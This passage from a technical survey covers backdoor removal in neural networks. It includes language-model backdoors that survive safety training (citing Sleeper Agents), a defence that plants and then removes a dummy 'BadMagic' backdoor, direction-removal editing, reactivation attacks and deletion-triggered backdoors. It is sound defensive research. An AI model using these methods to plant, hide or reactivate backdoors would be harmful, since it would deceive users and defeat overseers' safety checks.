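|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 8.9 | 89.6 | 93.9 |
| Fixed sentence | 100.0 | 15.4 | 82.6 | 90.7 |
| Bible style | 90.2 | 31.9 | 65.9 | 79.8 |
| Sentence structure | 98.5 | 33.0 | 63.0 | 76.1 |

After clipping, the average attack success rate (ASR) was 22.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 90.7%. Clipping worked much better against inserted words than against rewritten texts. Part of the remaining ASR comes from texts that are hard to classify after rewriting, even for a model without a backdoor. On a two-class hate-speech dataset, such a model mislabelled 33.8% of the Bible-style texts, and the clipped model mislabelled 36.4%. On film reviews, however, the model without a backdoor mislabelled 19.6% and the clipped model 53.7%, so a large part of the backdoor must have survived.

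The full method clips an input's activations only if unusually many of them are more than three standard deviations from their means on clean data. This raised clean accuracy to 93.1% and the attack success rate to 23.9%. The two older defences in the comparison, which delete suspicious words, left average attack success rates above 70%, largely because a rewritten text has no single trigger word to delete.

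Yi and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack on the film reviews that penalized any difference between clean and triggered activations during training. Recovered accuracy fell from 57.2% to 43.6% for the sentence-structure trigger and from 46.3% to 38.4% for the Bible style. With only two classes, accuracy below 50% means that both attacks succeeded more than half the time, though Yi and colleagues describe the method as resistant because the drops are moderate.

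### Why generated text is harder to protect

BERT's task still has a fixed set of classes, and the attacker targets one of them. A model that generates text can produce almost anything, and an attacker might want it to insult the user, refuse harmless requests, answer dangerous ones or write insecure code. MMAC's method of limiting the largest margin is hard to apply here, because the model should assign extremely high probability to the word that follows "the United States of", while insecure code can consist entirely of ordinary, moderately likely tokens.

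The trigger can also be harder to recognise, because it may be a writing style, a sentence structure or a set of phrases that are scattered through a long prompt and activate the backdoor only when all are present.

A small clean set is another weak point. A defender can cover all ten CIFAR-10 classes many times over with 2,500 images, but 2,500 texts cannot cover everything people ask a general-purpose model to do. If the clean set contains no Welsh, for example, clipping could disable neurons that respond only to Welsh. UNIT's cross-entropy loss would be easy to adapt, since language models learn to predict the next token with the same loss, but the defender would have to decide which abilities to check and how much of each to give up.

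Fine-tuning on ordinary examples may not remove a backdoor either. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024). *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026) cites it for showing that backdoors can persist through safety training, which teaches a model to behave acceptably. As with image classifiers, training without the trigger may barely change the weights behind the backdoor, so several newer methods use a substitute for the trigger or act on the activations that the trigger changes.

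### Planting a second backdoor in order to remove the first

In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) use their own trigger as the substitute. The defender must know what the attacker wants the model to do, but doesn't need to know the attacker's trigger. If the attacker wants the model to answer harmful requests, the defender does the following.

1. Choose a dummy trigger, such as the word "BadMagic".
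2. Fine-tune the model on 200 harmful requests that contain the dummy trigger, paired with harmful answers. Include 200 harmful requests without it, paired with refusals.
3. Fine-tune the model again on 200 harmful requests with the dummy trigger, this time paired with refusals.

The second round removes the dummy backdoor, in the hope that the attacker's backdoor disappears with it. This could happen if both backdoors use the same internal route from refusing to answering. To check, Iwahana and colleagues trained models with two backdoors and compared the average change in activations that each trigger caused. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarity between these changes was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 for different types, where 1 means the changes point in the same direction.

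Two triggers might cause similar activations simply because they produce similar answers. The control for this was an optimised suffix that makes a model answer harmful requests without a backdoor. Even when the answers closely matched, the backdoors' effects on the activations resembled each other more than they resembled the suffix's effect, but this comparison used only 16 prompts.

The repair reduced the average ASR from 80.1% to 1.8% across three 7- or 8-billion-parameter models and three types of trigger, and took under nine minutes per model. The next table compares this repair with others on Llama-3.1-8B. The figures are ASRs in per cent, measured on 99 harmful requests.

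| Repair | Random string | Shakespearean style | Question structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.84 | 92.93 | 77.78 |
| Fine-tuning on refusals | 57.58 | 87.88 | 24.24 |
| CROW | 75.76 | 90.91 | 76.77 |
| BEEAR | 8.08 | 58.59 | 16.16 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1.01 | 7.07 | 2.02 |

CROW fine-tunes the model so that activations in neighbouring layers point in similar directions. BEEAR searches for a change to the activations that produces harmful answers and trains the model to resist it. BEEAR nearly stopped the random-string attack, but the model's helpfulness score fell from 5.30 to 1.59 out of 10. The dummy method slightly raised Llama's scores but lowered Mistral's by about half a point.

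An attack counts as successful here if the model doesn't refuse, so a repair could lower the attack success rate just by making the model refuse more often. A test on mathematics problems avoids this by measuring accuracy instead. The attacker's trigger had reduced Llama's accuracy to 2%, and removing the dummy backdoor restored it to 70.5%, close to the 72% it achieved without a trigger. In that test, the dummy and the attacker's backdoor were trained into the model in the same run, which may make them more alike than they would be in a downloaded model.

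The method depends heavily on guessing the attacker's aim. When the dummy backdoor made the model insult users but the attacker's made it answer harmful requests, the attack success rate after repair was still 61.62% for Llama, 48.48% for Qwen and 83.84% for Mistral. A defender could plant and remove several dummy backdoors, but there is no limit to the possible aims. Iwahana and colleagues didn't test an attacker who deliberately makes the backdoor's activation changes differ from those of a likely dummy.

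### Removing a direction instead of limiting neurons

Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, changes the weights by direct calculation, without training. The defender must know the trigger, which a separate method must first identify. The defender calculates the average activations for responses with and without the trigger, then scales the difference to length 1 to get the backdoor's direction, $b$. The simplest repair would stop each layer from adding anything to the residual stream in that direction.

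However, $b$ overlaps with the directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. In one test, removing $b$ alone raised the share of harmful responses by 14 percentage points. NEEDLE therefore protects four refusal directions, which form the columns of a matrix $R$. It changes each output matrix $W$ to

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^\top W)}{\lVert u\rVert_2^2}, \qquad u = (I - RR^\top)\,b.$$

Here $u$ is the part of $b$ that lies outside the refusal directions. The new matrix adds nothing along $b$, since $b^\top W' = 0$, and adds the same as before along the refusal directions, since $R^\top W' = R^\top W$. NEEDLE edits the layers in order and corrects small changes in refusal that build up along the way. In the same test, this limited the rise in harmful responses to 5.8 points.

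The table gives average results for six attacks on each of two 4-billion-parameter models. A negative loss means that the model's benchmark scores improved.

| Repair | Gemma: ASR (%) | Gemma: capability loss (%) | Qwen: ASR (%) | Qwen: capability loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.50 | – | 99.08 | – |
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 69.25 | −0.77 | 65.42 | −2.00 |
| Fine-tuning with the known trigger | 29.42 | −0.70 | 29.58 | −1.90 |
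| CROW | 5.00 | 14.80 | 63.25 | 4.49 |
| BD-VAX | 37.58 | −1.64 | 27.75 | −3.89 |
| NEEDLE | 1.67 | 0.48 | 5.00 | 0.72 |

BD-VAX compares several deliberately backdoored copies of the model to find suspicious components, suppresses them and then fine-tunes the model. Like CROW, it doesn't need the trigger. NEEDLE does, so the fairest comparison for it is fine-tuning with the known trigger. When the backdoor inserted a secret key into code, fine-tuning left ASRs of 84% or more, while NEEDLE reduced them to zero. When the backdoor made the model refuse ordinary requests, fine-tuning left an ASR of 0.5%, compared with up to 15.5% for NEEDLE. NEEDLE has difficulty removing a refusal while protecting the directions that produce refusals.

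Half of the attacks used a type of trigger taken from *Sleeper Agents*, and NEEDLE reduced their success rates to between 0% and 15.5%. Kim and colleagues planted these backdoors in their own small models, so the results don't show that NEEDLE would repair the models in the original study.

Other methods leave the weights unchanged and steer the activations while the model runs. Kim and colleagues describe one such method, CS-ADS, and note that such methods slow the model down and often need a second model for comparison. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) instead identifies neurons that respond to trigger words and prunes them. Older methods can need a lot of computing resources on large models. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applied the pruning method ANP only to an adapter module of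 an 8-billion-parameter model, but still had to cut the clean set from 500 examples to 128.

NEEDLE's success also gives a reason to doubt that per-neuron clipping would work on generative models. If a trigger shifts the residual stream by a distance of 10 and spreads that shift evenly over 2,500 numbers, each number changes by only 0.2. Every neuron could easily stay within its normal range, even though the shift along the backdoor's direction is large. A defender who knew the direction could limit movement along it, but finding the direction in this way requires the trigger.

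## Checking that the backdoor is gone

Without the attacker's trigger, a defender can't measure a repaired network's attack success rate (ASR) and has to rely on published rates, which were measured on other networks. For example, UNIT's low ASR against a BadNets patch applies to a downloaded network only if any backdoor in it behaves like the one tested. That assumption is weak because most tests use simple, visible patches, according to a survey by Abad and colleagues, and an attacker who wants to stay hidden has little reason to use one.

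The defender can still run several checks. The table lists them roughly from the easiest to the most demanding.

| Check | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Overall clean accuracy | General damage from the repair | The backdoor, and damage to single classes |
| Clean accuracy of each class | Damage to a few classes | The backdoor |
| A search for inputs that push the network towards each class | A class that is still unusually easy to reach | Backdoors whose target class doesn't stand out |
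| The same repair on a copy with a planted backdoor | Whether the repair stops that kind of trigger and restores the source class | Triggers unlike the planted one |
| A brief further fine-tune of the repaired copy | Whether the repair left the planted backdoor dormant | Backdoors that return in some other way |

The detector in *MM-BD* already runs the search for each class without needing the trigger. It is much less useful after MMAC, because MMAC chooses its bounds to reduce the same margin that the detector measures, so a small margin mainly shows that the optimisation worked.

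Only the last two checks measure an ASR, and they measure it for a backdoor that the defender plants in a copy of the network. The defender copies the unrepaired network, trains the copy briefly on a mix of clean images and images carrying the defender's own trigger, and then repairs the copy exactly as they repair the original. Wu and Wang suggested something similar for choosing pruning settings. The result can be fairly precise for the planted trigger: if none of 300 triggered images is classified as the target class, the true ASR is below about 1% with 95% confidence. It is only weak evidence about the attacker's trigger, partly because the network may have stored the two backdoors differently. It learned the planted one in a few late passes, but probably learned the attacker's alongside everything else.

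### Removed or only dormant

A repaired network can ignore the trigger and still contain most of the backdoor. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested for this by measuring how quickly repaired networks relearn an old trigger. They backdoored ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with four attacks, poisoning 5% of the training images, and repaired the networks with five existing methods. They then fine-tuned each repaired network for five passes on 1,000 images, of which between one and ten, depending on the attack, had the original trigger and the target label.

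They ran the same test on a network that had never had a backdoor. They also compared against "exact purification", which fine-tunes on images that have the real trigger and correct labels, so only someone who knows the trigger can use it. The table shows averages over the four attacks.

| Network | ASR before further fine-tuning (%) | ASR after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7 | 2.7 |
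| Exact purification | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| ANP | 1.5 | 83.9 |
| FT-SAM | 3.0 | 87.3 |
| BTI-DBF(U) | 1.5 | 92.1 |
| FST | 0.7 | 93.9 |
| I-BAU | 2.9 | 98.3 |
| PAM | 2.2 | 4.6 |

All five existing methods reduced the ASR to 3% or less, but fine-tuning on a handful of poisoned images restored most of the original ASR each time. FST had the lowest ASR after repair but the second-highest after this fine-tuning. A low ASR after repair therefore doesn't predict whether the repair will last.

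The test works only if the network without a backdoor stays near zero. That network would also have learned the trigger if trained on ten BadNets images instead of five, so Min and colleagues used very few images. Anyone who repeats the test with more images could mistake ordinary learning for a dormant backdoor.

To find out why the backdoors returned so fast, they mixed the weights of each backdoored network with those of its repaired version. For most repairs, the ASR exceeded 20% once the backdoored weights made up more than half of the mixture. After exact purification, it stayed at 2% or less until the backdoored weights made up about 80%. The ordinary repairs had apparently changed the weights just enough to stop the network from responding to the trigger, leaving them close to weights that would make it respond again.

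Their own repair, Path-Aware Minimization or PAM, tries to move further away. It trains on clean images and imitation triggers, but calculates each gradient at weights shifted part of the way back towards the backdoored network:

$$\min_W\; L\left(W + \rho\,\frac{W_0 - W}{\lVert W_0 - W\rVert_2}\right).$$

Here $W_0$ is the backdoored weights, $W$ is the current weights, and $\rho$ is the size of the shift. The backdoor is stronger at the shifted weights, so the gradient doesn't vanish as soon as the current weights ignore the trigger. PAM did well on CIFAR-10, but on Tiny ImageNet an input-specific backdoor returned to 14.26%. The CIFAR-10 tests used a $\rho$ of 0.5 for two attacks and 0.9 for the other two. A defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't choose $\rho$ this way. The paper also suggests choosing $\rho$ so that clean accuracy stays above a fixed level, such as 92%, which is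 more practical.

To exploit this weakness, an attacker needs some influence over later training, which they might get if a user adapts the repaired network with images collected from the internet. Min and colleagues also found that small extra changes to the triggered images could often reactivate the backdoor without changing the weights. These image changes raised the ASR by 66 percentage points on average.

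Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, looked for dormant backdoors in the activations. They selected the neurons that the trigger changes most and compared their activations on triggered images in three networks: the backdoored one, its repaired version and a clean one. If $S_l(a,b)$ is the similarity of networks $a$ and $b$ in layer $l$, and $N$ is the number of layers, their backdoor existence coefficient is

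$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S_l(\text{repaired},\text{backdoored}) - S_l(\text{clean},\text{backdoored})}{1 - S_l(\text{clean},\text{backdoored})}.$$

The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for the clean one. If the clean network's similarity to the backdoored one is 0.4 in every layer, and the repaired network's is 0.85, the coefficient is (0.85 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.75. FST scored high even though its ASR was close to zero, while I-BAU and FT-SAM scored relatively low. Yet I-BAU's backdoors came back most completely in the fine-tuning test, so the coefficient and that test seem to measure different properties. A defender can't calculate the coefficient, because it requires both the trigger and a clean network.

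Zhu and colleagues then searched for small changes to the original trigger that would make it work again. Across seven attacks and six repairs on CIFAR-10, the average ASR rose from 17.0% to 93.9% when the attacker could see the repaired network's weights. The same search succeeded 85.0% of the time on clean networks, which had no backdoor to reactivate, because small, carefully chosen changes can mislead almost any image classifier. Most of the CIFAR-10 result is therefore weak evidence of dormant backdoors. On Tiny ImageNet, the search succeeded 71.0% of the time on repaired networks and 39.8% on clean ones. This much larger difference suggests that something of the backdoors remained after repair.

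Neither study tested a clipped network, but no test is needed to show that removing the bounds restores the backdoor, even without poisoned images. Someone could remove them by accident, for instance by converting the network to a format that doesn't support clipping. The defender should check that no activation in the deployed version exceeds its bound.

It is less clear whether a clipped network would relearn its backdoor quickly with the bounds still in place. When a neuron is above its bound, small changes to its weights don't change its output, so further training can't easily strengthen that output. But training could make the trigger act through neurons still below their bounds, and the network already has most of the weights this would require.

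### A backdoor that waits for a deletion request

In these studies the backdoor was active before the repair. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one that is dormant when training ends. It exploits machine unlearning, which removes the influence of particular training examples from a finished model, such as when the person who supplied them asks for their deletion. The attacker contributes two sets of altered images, all with correct labels. One set teaches the network the trigger, and the other suppresses its effect. When the attacker later has some of the suppressing images deleted, the backdoor becomes active.

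In the CIFAR-10 tests, the first set made up 1% of the training images and the second 3%, and the attacker had 250 images deleted. Across three unlearning methods, the attack success rate rose from 8.91–13.74% before the deletion to 86.99–89.01% after it. On ten classes from ImageNet, it rose from at most 14.35% to at least 80.30%.

Before the deletion, even a defender who had the trigger would have seen only a slightly raised ASR. When Zhao and colleagues applied the pruning step of Fine-Pruning at that stage, the ASR stayed low, so the repair would have looked successful even if it had removed nothing. After the deletion, pruning lowered the ASR only when it removed so many neurons that clean accuracy dropped substantially.

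Two of the three unlearning methods also reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 10 to 13 points. The model's owner would notice such a drop, but it wouldn't be evidence of an attack, because deleting the same number of ordinary images reduced accuracy by a similar amount.

The study doesn't show whether a repair made before the deletion would still work afterward. Deletion requests can't change a file that a user has already downloaded, so the danger comes from updated versions. A defender should repeat the repair and the checks on each one.

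### Other triggers for the same backdoor

A repair could also teach a network to ignore one pattern but leave it open to others that have the same effect. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) searched for such alternative triggers in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*. Like NEEDLE, they began with the backdoor's direction, which is the difference between the average activations with and without the trigger. They measured it in a late layer. They then looked for a small change to each clean image that would make the network choose the target class and move the activations in that direction.

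They applied the search to ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that had been repaired with one of two methods. BAN fine-tunes a network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD was used here with a teacher trained on clean data. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
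|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73 | 80.88 | 8.92 | 63.38 |
| Blend | 9.44 | 87.48 | 7.86 | 79.11 |
| WaNet | 8.58 | 81.96 | 10.37 | 68.06 |
| Input-specific | 21.13 | 74.22 | 10.43 | 85.02 |

These rates seem to include images from the target class, so a clean network would score about 10%. By the usual measure, then, seven of the eight repairs had succeeded.

Abad and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on images with the real trigger and correct labels, much like exact purification. The original trigger mostly stopped working, except when it was input-specific, but alternative triggers often remained effective. This kind of repair held up best in Min and colleagues' test but did poorly in this one. The results are compatible because Min and colleagues' test measures how fast a network relearns a particular pattern, while this one measures whether any small change to an image can lead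 to the target class.

It is harder to show that the alternative triggers use the backdoor. Each one is a change calculated for a single image, and the study doesn't report how often the same search would succeed on a clean network. In Zhu and colleagues' control on CIFAR-10, even one change shared by all images usually succeeded on a clean network. An ordinary search that ignored the backdoor's direction also reached the target class for 98.18% of images on the unrepaired BadNets network. The networks were only about 79% accurate on clean images, which may have made them easier to mislead.

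The best evidence for a connection is that moving the activations of 100 clean images along the estimated direction raised the average probability of the target class from about 7% to nearly 100%. This shows that the direction affects the backdoored network's predictions, but not that every successful change depends on it.

When the search could end in any wrong class, the target class was among the least common results. A defender who looks only at where these searches end could therefore conclude that there is no backdoor. A better check is to run a separate search towards each class, before and after the repair, and look for a class that takes much smaller changes to reach than the others.

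### Accuracy class by class

A repair can also do hidden damage to ordinary classification. Song and colleagues measure it by comparing each class's clean accuracy before and after the repair. If $A_c$ is the accuracy for class $c$, the loss for that class is

$$D_c = \max\big(0,\; A_c^{\text{before}} - A_c^{\text{after}}\big).$$

The worst-class loss is the largest $D_c$. The tail loss is the average $D_c$ over the worst-affected fifth of the classes, such as the worst 20 out of 100. Classes that improve count as zero, so their gains can't cancel another class's loss.

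Consider a hypothetical network with 100 classes and 100 test images in each.

| Number of classes | Change in each (points) | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −50 | −50 |
| 4 | −10 | −40 |
| 15 | −2 | −30 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 | +2 | +120 |

The changes add up to zero, so overall accuracy is unchanged. The worst-class loss is 50 points, and the tail loss is (50 + 40 + 30) / 20 = 6 points. Even without offsetting gains, the 50-point loss in one class would lower overall accuracy by only half a point.

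Real repairs come close to this. The D3 repair mentioned earlier raised overall accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 0.72 points, but the worst class lost 24 to 26 points in each of three repetitions. The tail loss was 11.13 points, so the other 80 classes must have gained nearly 4 points on average. ANP lowered overall accuracy by only 1.91 points on a CIFAR-100 network with a BadNets backdoor, but one class lost 52 points. On German traffic signs, I-BAU raised overall accuracy by 0.69 points after an input-specific attack, but one kind of sign lost 25.19 points.

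The class that lost 52 points was the attacker's target class, which makes sense if pruning removes neurons that the target class shares with the backdoor. But in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the target class was never the worst affected. Different repairs also damaged different classes, so a defender can't rely on a list of vulnerable classes from someone else's test.

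Small losses in this study could be due to chance. Suppose a repair randomly changes the predictions on each class's 100 test images, making an average of five right answers wrong and five wrong answers right. With 100 classes, the largest loss would typically still be about 8 points. Plain fine-tuning's worst-class loss of 9 points against WaNet on CIFAR-100 may therefore mean little, but random changes like these can't explain a loss of 25 or 52 points.

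Song and colleagues didn't test clipping either. The earlier bird neuron example suggests that clipping could easily cause the same kind of damage. UNIT's usual limit wouldn't prevent this, because with 100 equally common classes, an overall loss of 2 points is enough for four classes to lose 50 points each.

Checking every class requires more images than learning the bounds does. With 2,500 clean images and 100 classes, the defender has 25 images per class. If the defender reserves a fifth of them for validation, each class has five validation images, and a single error changes that class's accuracy by 20 points.

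### An acceptance procedure

The defender should decide before testing what results would make them reject the network, because it is tempting to relax the criteria after seeing them.

1. **Plant test backdoors.** Make several copies of the unrepaired network and plant a different kind of trigger in each, including at least one patch, one faint pattern across the whole image and one clean-label attack. Vary the target class. Check that each trigger works, then repair every copy with the settings intended for the real network. Measure the ASR on images from outside the target class.
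2. **Measure recovered accuracy on the same copies.** Compare it with the accuracy of the original network, without the planted backdoor, on the same triggered images. This shows how much of the remaining error comes from the trigger covering or distorting the picture.
3. **Repair the real network and test each class.** Use images that played no part in the repair, if possible about 100 per class. Pay most attention to the classes whose errors would be most dangerous, such as stop signs.
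4. **Search towards each class.** Do this on the real network before and after the repair, and investigate any class that remains unusually easy to reach.
5. **Briefly fine-tune the repaired copies.** Add a few images with the planted trigger and target label to about 1,000 clean ones, and train for five passes. Give the original network the same training as a control, and use fewer triggered images if it learns the trigger too. For a clipped copy, keep the bounds in place.
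6. **Test the version that will actually run.** For a clipped network, confirm that the bounds are active. Repeat the procedure after any update, further training or deletion of training data.
7. **Record what remains untested.** List the triggers and target classes that the tests covered, the classes with too few images, and the attacks that nobody tried, including attacks by someone who knows the repair.

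Many repairs will probably fail the fifth step, as all five existing methods did in Min and colleagues' test. A network that fails may still be usable if its weights will never change again, but it can't safely be adapted later with images from an untrusted source.

In the final record for a traffic-sign network, a tester might report that the repair stopped the planted patch and blend triggers from working, but that a faint chessboard pattern still worked as a trigger on 12% of images. The tester might add that six of the 43 kinds of sign had fewer than 30 test images, and that all the triggers were digital, with no photographs of marked signs on real roads.
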